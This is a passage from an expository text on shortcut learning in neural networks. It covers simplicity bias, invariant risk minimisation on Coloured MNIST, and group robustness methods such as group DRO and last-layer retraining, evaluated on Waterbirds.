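The backgrounds of the cows and camels and the weather in the tank story predicted the answer at least as well as the core feature did. But a neural network can also rely on a less predictive feature if that feature is easier to learn. Researchers call this tendency *simplicity bias*.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues demonstrated it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) with lists of 50 numbers, each list belonging to one of two classes. The first number was easy to use because its sign gave the class in 90% of the lists. In the other 10% it was near zero and carried no information, so a rule based on it was right only 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 numbers predicted the class perfectly but was harder to use, because the number line was divided into seven bands that alternated between the two classes. A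 rule needs one cut-off for the first number and six for any of the others.

The networks classified about 95% of new lists correctly. When the researchers shuffled the first number among the lists, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks were not using the 49 perfect predictors. Networks of the same kind, trained on as many lists but without the first number, reached 100%. This kind of network could therefore learn the bands, but did not while the first number was present, even when the researchers tried other training settings.

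Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in pictures that had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone was right 95.4% of the time. But in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks on this task over several rounds with a modified procedure, and the networks from later rounds contained more information about the photographs.

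### Two bits that predict nothing alone

These experiments show that simplicity bias occurs, but reveal little about how. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, chose a task simple enough that they could follow all of training mathematically. Each input is a row of *d* bits, each + or −. The correct answer is the *exclusive-or* of the first two bits, which is + if they differ and − if they are the same. The third bit agrees with the answer in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples, and the remaining bits are random.

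With λ = 0.1, the examples look like this. Each row makes up a quarter of the data.

| First bit | Second bit | Answer | How often the third bit is + |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | − | 10% |
| + | − | + | 90% |
| − | + | + | 90% |
| − | − | − | 10% |

Predicting the answer from the first bit alone is no better than guessing, because in the two rows where that bit is +, the answer is − once and + once. The same is true of the second bit, but the two together always give the answer. The third bit, which is the spurious feature here, matches the answer 90% of the time by itself, so a program that looks for single bits that go with the answer will find only that one. The core feature, which LaBonte and Muthukumar call the signal, is the combination of the first two bits.

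The network has two layers. Each of its *neurons* multiplies the input bits by a set of weights and adds up the results. If the total is negative, the neuron outputs zero. The network then multiplies each neuron's output by a further weight and averages them, and the sign of the average is its answer. Four neurons are enough to compute exclusive-or exactly:

```
f(x) = ½ [ max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)
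         − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂) ]
```

If the bits differ, one of the first two terms is 2 and the others are 0, so *f* = 1. If they are the same, one of the last two terms is 2 and *f* = −1. The network can therefore represent the perfect rule, and any failure to find it must come from training.

### The phases of training

All the network's weights start small and random. Training uses *stochastic gradient descent*, which shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on a batch of examples, then repeats this with the next batch. LaBonte and Muthukumar used fresh examples for every batch, so the network had nothing to memorise.

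At first, some neurons push the answer away from what the third bit indicates, because their weight on that bit and their output weight have opposite signs. In a very short opening phase, these neurons' weights on the third bit pass through zero and change sign. From then on, every neuron pushes the answer towards what the third bit indicates.

The weight on the third bit then grows exponentially, because a neuron's output weight and its weight on the third bit each make the other grow faster. The signal weights can grow in the same way, but they get a weaker initial push. Neither signal bit predicts anything alone, so a neuron moves towards exclusive-or only to the extent that it already happens to respond to the two bits in combination. Leaving aside slowly growing factors, this makes the initial push on the signal smaller by a factor of √*d*, or ten times smaller with 100 bits. By the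 end of this phase, the network's answer on almost every input is the third bit.

The last phase takes up most of the training. The weight on the third bit keeps growing, but more slowly, because the network already answers most examples correctly and confidently. As its confidence grows, the gradient on the signal weights shrinks exponentially. This holds them back more than their late start did, and they stay close to their starting size.

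The theorem describes the result. Call the examples in which the third bit agrees with the answer the majority, and those in which it disagrees the minority. With probability at least 1 − *d*^(−C), where *C* is a large constant, the trained network satisfies

```
majority accuracy  ≥  1 − d^(−C)   →  1
minority accuracy  ≤  d^(−C)       →  0      as d → ∞
```

So as the number of bits grows, the network gets almost every majority example right and almost every minority example wrong. Margalit Glasgow had proved that a network of this kind learns exclusive-or from roughly *d* examples when no bit offers a shortcut, again ignoring slowly growing factors. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that this much data is not enough when the third bit is informative.

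### Why a learned shortcut suppresses other features

A calculation with 1,000 examples shows where the suppression comes from. Under the usual measure of error, each example pushes on the weights in proportion to the probability the network assigns to the wrong answer. An untrained network assigns each answer a probability of 50%, so the 1,000 examples together push with a strength of 500.

Now suppose the network has learned to follow the third bit, with λ = 0.1. Its best policy is to be 90% confident. The 900 majority examples then push with a strength of 0.1 each, or 90 in total. The network gets the 100 minority examples wrong with 90% confidence, so they push with a strength of 0.9 each, which is also 90 in total. The two pushes on the third bit's weight are in opposite directions and cancel, so the weight stops growing. The pushes on the signal add up, because exclusive-or is right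 in both groups, but they total only 180 instead of 500, so the network now learns the signal at 36% of the speed it would without the shortcut.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derived the general factor, 4λ(1 − λ), in *Complexity Matters*. It is about 4% when one example in 100 is in the minority, and 0.4% when one in 1,000 is. The majority examples contain all the information needed to learn exclusive-or, but the network already gets them right, so they have little effect on its weights.

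Qiu and colleagues also measured the slowdown on longer versions of exclusive-or, where the answer depends on whether the number of minus bits is odd or even. Shortcuts that involved fewer bits delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a shortcut almost as complicated as the core feature caused a noticeable delay. The shortcut's reliability made little difference up to a threshold, above which the delay rose steeply. With unlimited fresh data, the networks eventually learned the core feature even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time.

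### When the signal catches up

That last finding does not contradict the theorem, which covers a limited amount of training and a minority that becomes rarer as the inputs get longer. The proof requires λ to be far smaller than 1/ln *d*, which falls slowly, from about 14% for a thousand bits to 7% for a million. The minority's share therefore approaches zero as the inputs get longer, and a network that gets the whole minority wrong can still have an average accuracy close to 100%. The proof also covers only two-layer networks, inputs made of bits, and a single shortcut competing with a single signal.

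LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and an idealised calculation, but no full proof, for a minority share that stays fixed. In the simulations, when the minority was large enough, the weight on the third bit grew too far and then shrank. This weakened the suppression, and after about 500 steps several neurons began to learn exclusive-or. The network formed two subnetworks, one responding to the signal and the other to the third bit, and could classify both groups correctly.

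The calculation follows one neuron and estimates how long the signal takes to overtake the shortcut:

```
time = ln(√γ / s) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ),     where γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ)
```

Here *s* is the size of the signal weight at the start, and γ is the confidence that the network reaches using the third bit alone. If *s* is 0.01, the wait is nearly five times as long with a minority of 1% as with a minority of 10%, and about 32 times as long with a minority of 0.1%. In practice, someone may well stop training before the signal catches up.

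The network retains the shortcut even after it learns the core feature. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a formula for the error of a network that has learned both features. Unless the network is completely certain of the core feature, it can slightly reduce its average error by leaning towards the shortcut. When the minority is 10%, the best contribution from the shortcut to the log-odds of an answer is ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for a network that uses only the shortcut. Minimising the error in the formula shows that the best contribution falls only to half of that, about 1.10, once the network is very confident about the core feature. This is harmless as long as the core feature is clear, but if that feature became hard to detect in new surroundings, the shortcut could decide the answer again.

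### What makes a feature easy

Exclusive-or is more complex than a single bit, but how easily a model learns a feature also depends on how strongly the feature appears in the input. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model with a core feature of strength β_c that is always right and a spurious feature of strength β_s that is right with probability α. The model favours the spurious feature early in training if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. A spurious feature that is right 95% of the time therefore needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature for the model to favour it early on.

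*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a feature as easier when its rule takes fewer bits to describe. In its account, a network behaves as if it were minimising the bits needed to write down its rule plus the bits needed to record the answers given that rule. Suppose the core rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but is always right, while the shortcut is right 90% of the time. Recording the answers then takes 0.47 bits per example with the shortcut and none with the core rule, so the core rule gives the shorter total after about 2,100 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, that happens after about 12,400 examples.

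In tests on altered pictures of handwritten digits, the dataset sizes at which this theory predicted a switch correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which networks switched. But more data sometimes hurt. When the pictures also contained complicated watermarks that predicted the answer only in the training environments, networks with enough data switched from the digit's shape to the watermarks. With less data, simplicity bias kept them on the shape, the reliable feature.

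The training method also affects which features a network relies on. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared stochastic gradient descent, which tends to learn features one at a time from strongest to weakest, with Muon, a newer method that learns them all at once. Their pictures showed a handwritten digit and a single pixel whose position also indicated the answer. Gradient descent relied on the pixel less than Muon did when the pixel was faint, and more when it was intense. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that smaller batches reduced a network's reliance on a shortcut, while adding random noise to the pictures increased it.

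### Reusing what the network has learned

Some remedies keep the features a network has already learned and change only how it combines them. Last-layer retraining, for instance, refits just the final weights on new examples. As Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, this can succeed only if ordinary training has learned the core feature as well as the spurious one. It should work for the separate subnetworks in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, because the new final weights can favour the signal neurons, but in the case their theorem describes, the network has barely any signal neurons.

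Other remedies depend on the network learning the shortcut before the core feature. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly and uses its mistakes to guess which examples are in the minority, so the training must be long enough for the network to learn the shortcut but too short for it to learn the core feature. Qiu and colleagues found that the method fails when the two features are about equally hard, because the network then learns them together.

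If the core feature is missing, the training has to change. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reports that methods for learning better features and methods for reusing them work well together. Another option is to raise the minority's share of the examples, λ, by collecting more minority examples or discarding some of the majority. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, the shortcut's early growth is proportional to ½ − λ, so raising λ from 1% to 10% slows it by less than a fifth. But it also raises the factor 4λ(1 − λ) from 4% to 36%, so once the network has learned the shortcut, it learns the signal about nine times as fast.

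## Coloured digits: looking for relationships that hold in every environment

Raising the minority's share of the examples works only if someone can identify the minority examples. Another family of methods needs only training data from several environments, with each example's environment recorded. These methods look for relationships that hold in every environment.

In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. The difference suggests that the link between cows and grass can change, while the link between cows and their shape is the same in both countries. Researchers usually lose this information by mixing data from different sources. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, came from many writers, but its makers shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets would contain similar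 mixtures of writers.

### Why causes should keep predicting

Suppose a harvest depends on rain, soil and chance. A new region may have less rain, but if crops grow there by the same process, a given amount of rain on a given soil still produces the same harvest on average. In symbols, if *Y* is the answer, P(*Y* | causal parents of *Y*) is the same in every environment that leaves the mechanism producing *Y* alone, where the causal parents are the direct causes. The economist Trygve Haavelmo made this point in the 1940s, according to Bühlmann's *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018). The relationship may change between environments if some parents are left out or if indirect causes are used instead. For example, an ocean current that brings drought predicts the harvest only where it still brings drought.

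Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved that such a relationship also gives the safest predictions. Consider every possible environment that preserves P(*Y* | parents). The rule that predicts the average of *Y* given its parents has the smallest worst-case squared error:

```
f(x) = E[Y | parents of Y]   minimises   max over environments e of  E_e[(Y − f(X))²]
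```

No rule can have a smaller worst-case error than the parents-only rule. For every environment, there is another with the same parents and answers in which all the other features are pure noise. The parents-only rule has the same error in both, and no rule can do better in the second.

The toy model with a cause, an answer and a symptom fits this result. In that model, shifting the symptom could raise the averaging rule's error without limit, but it could not raise the error of the rule that used only the cause.

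To apply this result to causal parents, we have to assume that:

- the recorded features include all the causal parents, and no unrecorded variable influences both them and the answer;
- no environment acts on the answer directly or changes how its parents produce it;
- environments can disturb the other features by any amount.

The second assumption has to hold in the new environment too, and nobody can test that with the training data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues think no useful guarantee about unseen environments is possible without such an assumption.

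The third assumption is often too pessimistic. Suppose no environment shifts the symptom by more than 2. The rule with the smallest worst-case error then gives the cause a weight of 5/6 and the symptom 1/6, and its error never exceeds 0.83, compared with 1 for the cause alone. If the limit is *C*, the best weight on the symptom is 1/(2 + *C*²), which reaches zero only when the shifts are unlimited. Bühlmann describes a method called anchor regression that makes this sort of compromise and lets the user choose how strong a shift to protect against. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, also found that a rule other than the causal one may do better when the disturbances are limited.

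### Testing every set of variables

Haavelmo reasoned from causes to stable relationships. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reasoned in the other direction and used stable relationships to find causes. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, works as follows:

1. Choose a set of features and find the best linear rule for predicting the answer from them.
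2. Test whether the rule and the spread of its errors are the same in every environment. Reject the set if they differ by more than chance would explain.
3. Do this for every possible set, including the empty one.
4. Report only the features that belong to all the accepted sets.

This example is based on a model from Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. We want to predict the harvest in two countries, A and B, from the rainfall and the amount of grain on the market, all measured as deviations from their averages. In both countries, the harvest equals the rainfall plus noise. Farmers sell their whole harvest in A and half of it in B, so the grain on the market equals the harvest in A, and half the harvest in B, plus more noise in each case. Each noise term has a variance of 1, and the rainfall has a variance of 1 in A and 3 in B.

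| Features | Best rule in A | Error in A | Best rule in B | Error in B | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | no |
| rain | rain | 1 | rain | 1 | yes |
| grain | 0.67 × grain | 0.67 | grain | 2 | no |
| rain and grain | 0.5 × rain + 0.5 × grain | 0.5 | 0.8 × rain + 0.4 × grain | 0.8 | no |

Only the set containing just rain passes, so the method correctly reports rain as a cause of the harvest.

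The result depends on how the environments differ. If the rainfall had a variance of 1 in both countries, the harvest would vary equally in both, and the empty set would also pass. The empty set shares no features with the set containing rain, so the method would return nothing. If the rainfall differed but farmers in both countries sold everything, two sets would pass, rain alone and rain with grain. The method would again select only rain, although the rule that also uses grain has half the error and is just as stable. Invariant causal prediction is designed to find causes, which are not always the best features for prediction.

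The final step limits false claims. If the test wrongly rejects a correct set at most 5% of the time, the true set of parents passes at least 95% of the time. When it passes, no feature outside it can be in every accepted set. The method therefore reports a non-causal feature at most 5% of the time, however few or similar the environments are. With a single environment, it reports nothing. Researchers can create environments by splitting one data set, for instance by date, but they must not split it by anything the answer influences.

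Because the method is this cautious, it may find very little. Bühlmann describes a search for causal links among 6,170 yeast genes. One environment consisted of 160 measurements of ordinary yeast, and the other of 1,479 measurements of yeast with one gene deleted. The method reported only eight links, six of which matched strong effects of deleting a gene.

### From recorded variables to learned features

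Invariant causal prediction is poorly suited to photographs. The number of sets of features it must test doubles with each extra feature, and an image has thousands of pixels, none of which is a cause or an effect by itself. The method also rejects the correct set if the answer is noisier in one environment than in another, because it compares the spread of the errors across environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed *invariant risk minimisation*, or IRM, which learns the features as well as the rule. It divides a model into two parts. The first part, Φ, turns the input into features, and the second, *w*, turns those features into an answer. The goal is to find features for which the same *w* is the best choice in every environment:

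```
minimise     Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ)                      over Φ and w
subject to   w minimises R_e(w ∘ Φ)            in every environment e
```

Here *R_e* is the average error in environment *e*. If Φ included the background of a cow photograph, the best *w* would give the background more weight in the country where 90% of cows stand on grass than in the one where 80% do, so no single *w* would be best in both.

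This problem is hard to solve, because checking the condition means training a separate *w* for every environment at each step. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the answer directly and reduces *w* to a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it:

```
minimise   Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]
```

If scaling the model's answers up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the training objective adds a penalty. The setting λ determines how much this penalty counts relative to ordinary error.

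### Coloured MNIST

To test IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits red or green. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and they flipped a random 25% of the labels. They then assigned the colours so that they matched the final labels more often in some environments than in others.

| | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
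| Shape indicates the right label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour indicates the right label | 80% | 90% | 10% |

The design needs the flipped labels. Without them, a model could label every digit correctly from its shape, and ordinary training would be less likely to make it rely on colour, although simplicity bias might still do so.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, which makes the penalty easy to calculate. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let the error be half the squared difference between the answer and the label. Suppose a model answers *b* for one colour and −*b* for the other. The slope in the penalty is then *b*(*b* − *r*), where *r* is the share of examples in which colour is right minus the share in which it is wrong. For colour, *r* is 0.6 in the first environment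 and 0.8 in the second, so the slope is zero in both only if *b* is zero. For shape, *r* is 0.5 in both environments, so a model that answers 0.5 for one shape and −0.5 for the other has a penalty of zero.

The penalty must be strong enough to outweigh the colour model's lower error. With *b* = 0.7, the colour model's errors in the two environments add up to 0.51, against 0.75 for the shape model. The colour model's squared slopes add up to only 0.0098, so λ must exceed about 24 for the shape model to have the better total.

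With full images, the results were as follows.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible colour-blind rule | 75% | 75% |

A rule that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test, so ordinary training mostly learned the colour. It probably exceeded 85% by memorising some of the flipped labels. IRM scored about 17 points lower than ordinary training on the training data, but 50 points higher in the test. Its test score was still 6 points below that of the network that saw no colour, so IRM had not quite learned to ignore colour.

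### Too few environments

Coloured MNIST has two training environments and only one misleading feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed how much these two numbers matter in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, some features have the same relationship to the label in every environment, while *d* "environmental" features have a relationship that changes. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so more examples from the same environments would not solve the problems they describe.

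If the features combine linearly, IRM finds the best stable rule when there are more than *d* environments. With *d* or fewer, its best solution generally relies on environmental features.

An example with two misleading features and two environments shows why. Suppose that green ground indicates "cow" with a strength of 3 in the first country and 1 in the second, while blue sky indicates it with a strength of 1 in the first and 3 in the second. Each feature's strength changes, but if the features are equally noisy, their sum has a strength of 4 in both countries and satisfies IRM's condition. IRM will use the sum because it reduces the error. In a third country, where both relationships are reversed, the sum favours the wrong answer. A third training environment with strengths of 2 and 1 would have exposed the problem, because no weighted combination of the two features has the same strength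 in all three training environments.

Photographs may have a great many environmental features, and few data sets have that many environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that IRM may select a rule that uses *only* environmental features, if these are informative enough. Arjovsky and colleagues had already called their theorem pessimistic about the number of environments needed, and noted that two were often enough in their experiments.

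For nonlinear problems, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a model that uses only the stable features on inputs close to those of the training environments. On all other inputs, it uses every feature, as an ordinarily trained model would. Because it uses only the stable features on almost all the training examples, the practical penalty is close to zero, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. But in a sufficiently different environment, the model uses every feature on nearly all inputs. If the misleading relationships are strongly enough reversed there, it gets about 97% of the answers wrong.

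This proves that a model can score nearly perfectly on IRM's objective without being stable. It doesn't prove that training would produce such an odd model. Still, IRM was meant for environments unlike the training ones, and its objective doesn't protect against this model there.

Kamath and colleagues found that the practical version of IRM, which uses a single number for *w*, can fail even with a simple model. They kept the two bits but made shape right 90% of the time, and colour right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The full version of IRM learned to use shape alone, while the practical version learned a rule that used colour more than ordinary training did. When colour was right only 10% of the time, the errors were 0.18 for the full version, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical version.

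The simplified version fails because it checks only one number per environment. In the first environment, the learned rule is slightly too confident when shape and colour agree (0.956, where 0.946 would be best) and not confident enough when they disagree (0.294 instead of 0.385). These mistakes cancel in the penalty, as do the corresponding mistakes in the second environment. The harm is limited in this example because all three rules give the same labels and differ only in confidence. But the failure persists even with infinitely many training environments.

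### Making the errors equal

A colour-based rule has another telltale property, which is that its error rate changes. In Coloured MNIST it is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, while a shape-based rule is wrong 25% of the time in both. *Risk extrapolation*, or REx, penalises such differences. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed it a few months before Rosenfeld and colleagues published their objections, as an alternative to IRM. Its simpler version minimises

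```
Σ R_e  +  β · variance of the R_e across environments
```

If *R_e* is the error rate, the colour rule scores 0.30 + 0.0025β and the shape rule scores 0.50, so the shape rule is better when β is above 80. "Extrapolation" refers to what happens beyond the training environments. When colour's reliability falls from 90% to 80%, the colour rule's error rises from 10% to 20%. If that trend continues until colour is right 10% of the time, the error reaches 90%. The trend is flat for a rule that has the same error in every training environment.

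REx scored 68.7% in the test environment of Coloured MNIST, about the same as IRM. It did better than IRM when the training environments also differed in how common each class, digit or shade of colour was. But neither method was easy to use. For one strong imbalance of each kind, the researchers tried 340 random settings. IRM never exceeded 50% accuracy, and REx exceeded 50% in only 2% to 24% of trials.

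Unlike IRM, REx can go wrong when the labels are noisier in one environment than in another. Even a perfect rule then has unequal errors, and REx can reduce the penalty by making predictions worse where the labels are clean. But *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) shows that equal errors can be the safer requirement when an unrecorded variable influences both the features and the answer. In the linear models it studies, the causal rule may then fail the kind of test used in invariant causal prediction, but it still has the same error in every environment, as long as no environment acts on the answer.

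The objections to IRM also apply to REx. Rosenfeld and colleagues extended their results to it, including the one about the number of environments.

Both methods also require users to choose λ or β. On Coloured MNIST, trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data favours a penalty too weak to work, because colour gives 85% accuracy in the training environments and shape only 75%. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the Coloured MNIST figures in their comparison came from tuning on the test environment. They also used DomainBed, a set of tests in which researchers choose the settings without seeing the test environment. On its version of Coloured MNIST, ordinary training scored 52.0%, IRM 51.8% and REx 52.1%. These scores are averages over tests in which each environment in turn is the unseen one, so they aren't comparable with the earlier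 figures, but IRM and REx no longer have an advantage over ordinary training. The three methods also scored similarly on DomainBed's photographs.

### When some causes are missing

By 2026, many researchers doubted that stable features alone were the best basis for prediction. In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) review evidence that models restricted to causal or invariant features often do no better than ordinarily trained models, including on tabular data. They attribute this partly to the failure of the minimax result's first assumption, that the data include all the causal parents.

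In their example, the answer is the sum of a recorded cause, an unrecorded cause and noise. A third variable is a proxy for the unrecorded cause but does not cause the answer. It equals the unrecorded cause minus the recorded one, plus noise. Each cause and noise term has a variance of 1. Predicting the answer from the recorded cause alone gives an error of 2, and adding the proxy reduces it to 1.5.

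Suppose that we fit both rules to these data and then use them after something has changed.

| Change | Error with recorded cause alone | Error with proxy added |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1.5 |
| unrecorded cause rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| proxy gains noise with a variance of 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

When the unrecorded cause shifts, the supposedly safe rule has more than twice the error of the other rule. The shift changes the relationship between the answer and the *recorded* causes, even though the mechanism that produces the answer stays the same. Using the proxy increases the error only when something disturbs the proxy directly.

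Zuo and Wang propose learning when to use the proxy. Extra noise in a proxy changes its variance and its correlation with the recorded cause, and their method can measure both in a new environment without knowing any answers there. It learns from many training environments which measurements indicate that the proxy is still useful, and then determines whether to include it. It predicted better than any fixed choice of features in their simulations and two applications, although the gain was small in the one that used census data on income.

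Work on the original methods also continues. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) uses a form of invariant risk minimisation as one step in generating data on what would have happened under a different intervention. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) applies ideas from the physics of phase transitions to invariant learning. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) examines how much data such learning needs.

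Some of the training environments for Zuo and Wang's method must contain shifts that make the proxy unreliable, or the method cannot learn to recognise such shifts. Even then, if a shift in the unrecorded cause and a shift in the proxy change the recorded features in the same way, no measurement of those features can show whether to trust the proxy.

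## Waterbirds: protecting the rare combinations

Invariant risk minimisation and related methods compare data from several environments. When all the data come from one source, researchers can concentrate on the few training examples in which the misleading feature would lead to the wrong label. They usually test such methods on Waterbirds, a data set that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. The backgrounds show either water or forest, and 95% of the training birds of each kind appear on the matching background.

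| Training pictures | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test pictures, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough examples to measure accuracy in the rare groups. Researchers compute average accuracy by weighting the groups by their shares of the training data.

Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet-50, the same image network as Xiao and colleagues, and started from a version already trained on ImageNet. After ordinary training on Waterbirds, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training pictures, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

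The network classified every training picture correctly, including the rare ones. It had presumably learned some of the rare ones from details unique to each picture, which didn't help it classify new pictures.

### Raising the weight of the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, minimises the error of whichever group has the highest error, instead of the average error. Someone must label the group of every training picture, but the model doesn't need to know the group of a picture it classifies later. The version that Sagawa and colleagues introduced works as follows:

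1. Give each group *g* the same weight, *q_g*. With four groups, this is ¼.
2. Choose a group at random and a picture from it, and calculate the model's error ℓ on that picture.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size. Then divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce its error on the picture, with a step proportional to *q_g*. Return to step 2.

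Suppose η is 0.1, and the error is 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for each of the other groups. After one picture from each group, the weight of waterbirds on land rises from 25% to 29%. After ten from each, it would be 69% if the errors stayed the same. In practice, the network improves on the heavily weighted group, so the group's weight grows more slowly.

With the usual training settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to only 76.9%, and on the celebrity photographs it did no better than ordinary training. A large network can fit the training pictures almost perfectly, so the training error is close to zero in every group and group DRO has almost nothing left to improve.

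The remedy is strong *regularisation*, which means restricting a network so that it cannot fit its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds. In one, they penalised large connection strengths 10,000 times more heavily than usual. In the other, they stopped training after one pass through the data instead of 300.

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
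| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Regularisation made ordinary training worse. A network restricted in this way has to get some training pictures wrong, and misclassifying the rare ones raises the average loss least. With the strong penalty, ordinary training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training pictures correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

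Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test pictures. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n* to each group's error, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a constant chosen by trial. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the small group. After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. Average accuracy was 93.5% with group DRO and 97.0% with ordinary training.

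Showing the network equal numbers of pictures from each group is simpler and achieved much of this gain, scoring 88.0%. But on a task about pairs of sentences, equal sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, while group DRO scored 77.7%. Equal sampling fixes each group's weight in advance, and on the sentence task it seems to have emphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others.

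### Training on the first model's mistakes

Labelling the group of every training example takes a lot of work. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that avoids this. It collects the training pictures that a briefly trained network gets wrong, then trains a second network on all the pictures, with the collected ones repeated many times. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training, but average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%.

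The collected pictures included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but these made up only 19% of the collection. The published figures imply that just over half of the collection was waterbirds on *water*, for which the background gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network got these wrong because waterbirds of any kind are scarce, at 23% of the training pictures.

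Repeating the pictures of waterbirds on water helped, since worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% when the researchers removed them from the collection. When they instead swapped every collected picture for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy was 86.0%, barely different from the original result. The method therefore seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups, not by finding particularly instructive pictures.

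The method still needs some group labels. Liu and colleagues chose the length of the first training and the number of repetitions by checking worst-group accuracy on a *validation set*, labelled pictures held out for choosing settings. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5%. It was still 86.9% when they used worst-group accuracy on a validation set of only 119 pictures, but 76.0% with half as many.

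### Retraining only the last layer

In a typical image network, the earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called learned features, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of them. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network in the ordinary way and then replaced only the last layer, a method called *deep feature reweighting*. They fitted the new layer by logistic regression on a sample from the validation set with equal numbers from each group. To make better use of the data, they did this with ten such samples and averaged the weights.

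| Method | Pictures with group labels | Worst group | Average | Worst group with ordinary training, same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4% | 93.5% | 63.7% |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 86.7% | 93.3% | 72.6% |
| Deep feature reweighting | validation | 92.9% | 94.2% | 74.9% |

Deep feature reweighting works because the network has already learned to recognise the birds but gives the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by showing networks the test birds on plain grey. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds pictures scored 73.8% on its worst group with the backgrounds present and 93.7% with them removed. A network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background improved from 38.4% to 94%. Both scores without backgrounds were close to the 94.7% of a network trained with no link between bird and background.

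The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which may have given them features for recognising birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks without ImageNet, using pictures with a handwritten digit above a harder image, like those Shah and colleagues had used to show simplicity bias. When the digit indicated the correct label 95% or 99% of the time, a network given a new last layer could classify the harder images almost as well as a network trained on those images alone. When the digit always indicated the correct label, this still worked for some kinds of image, but much less well for cars and trucks.

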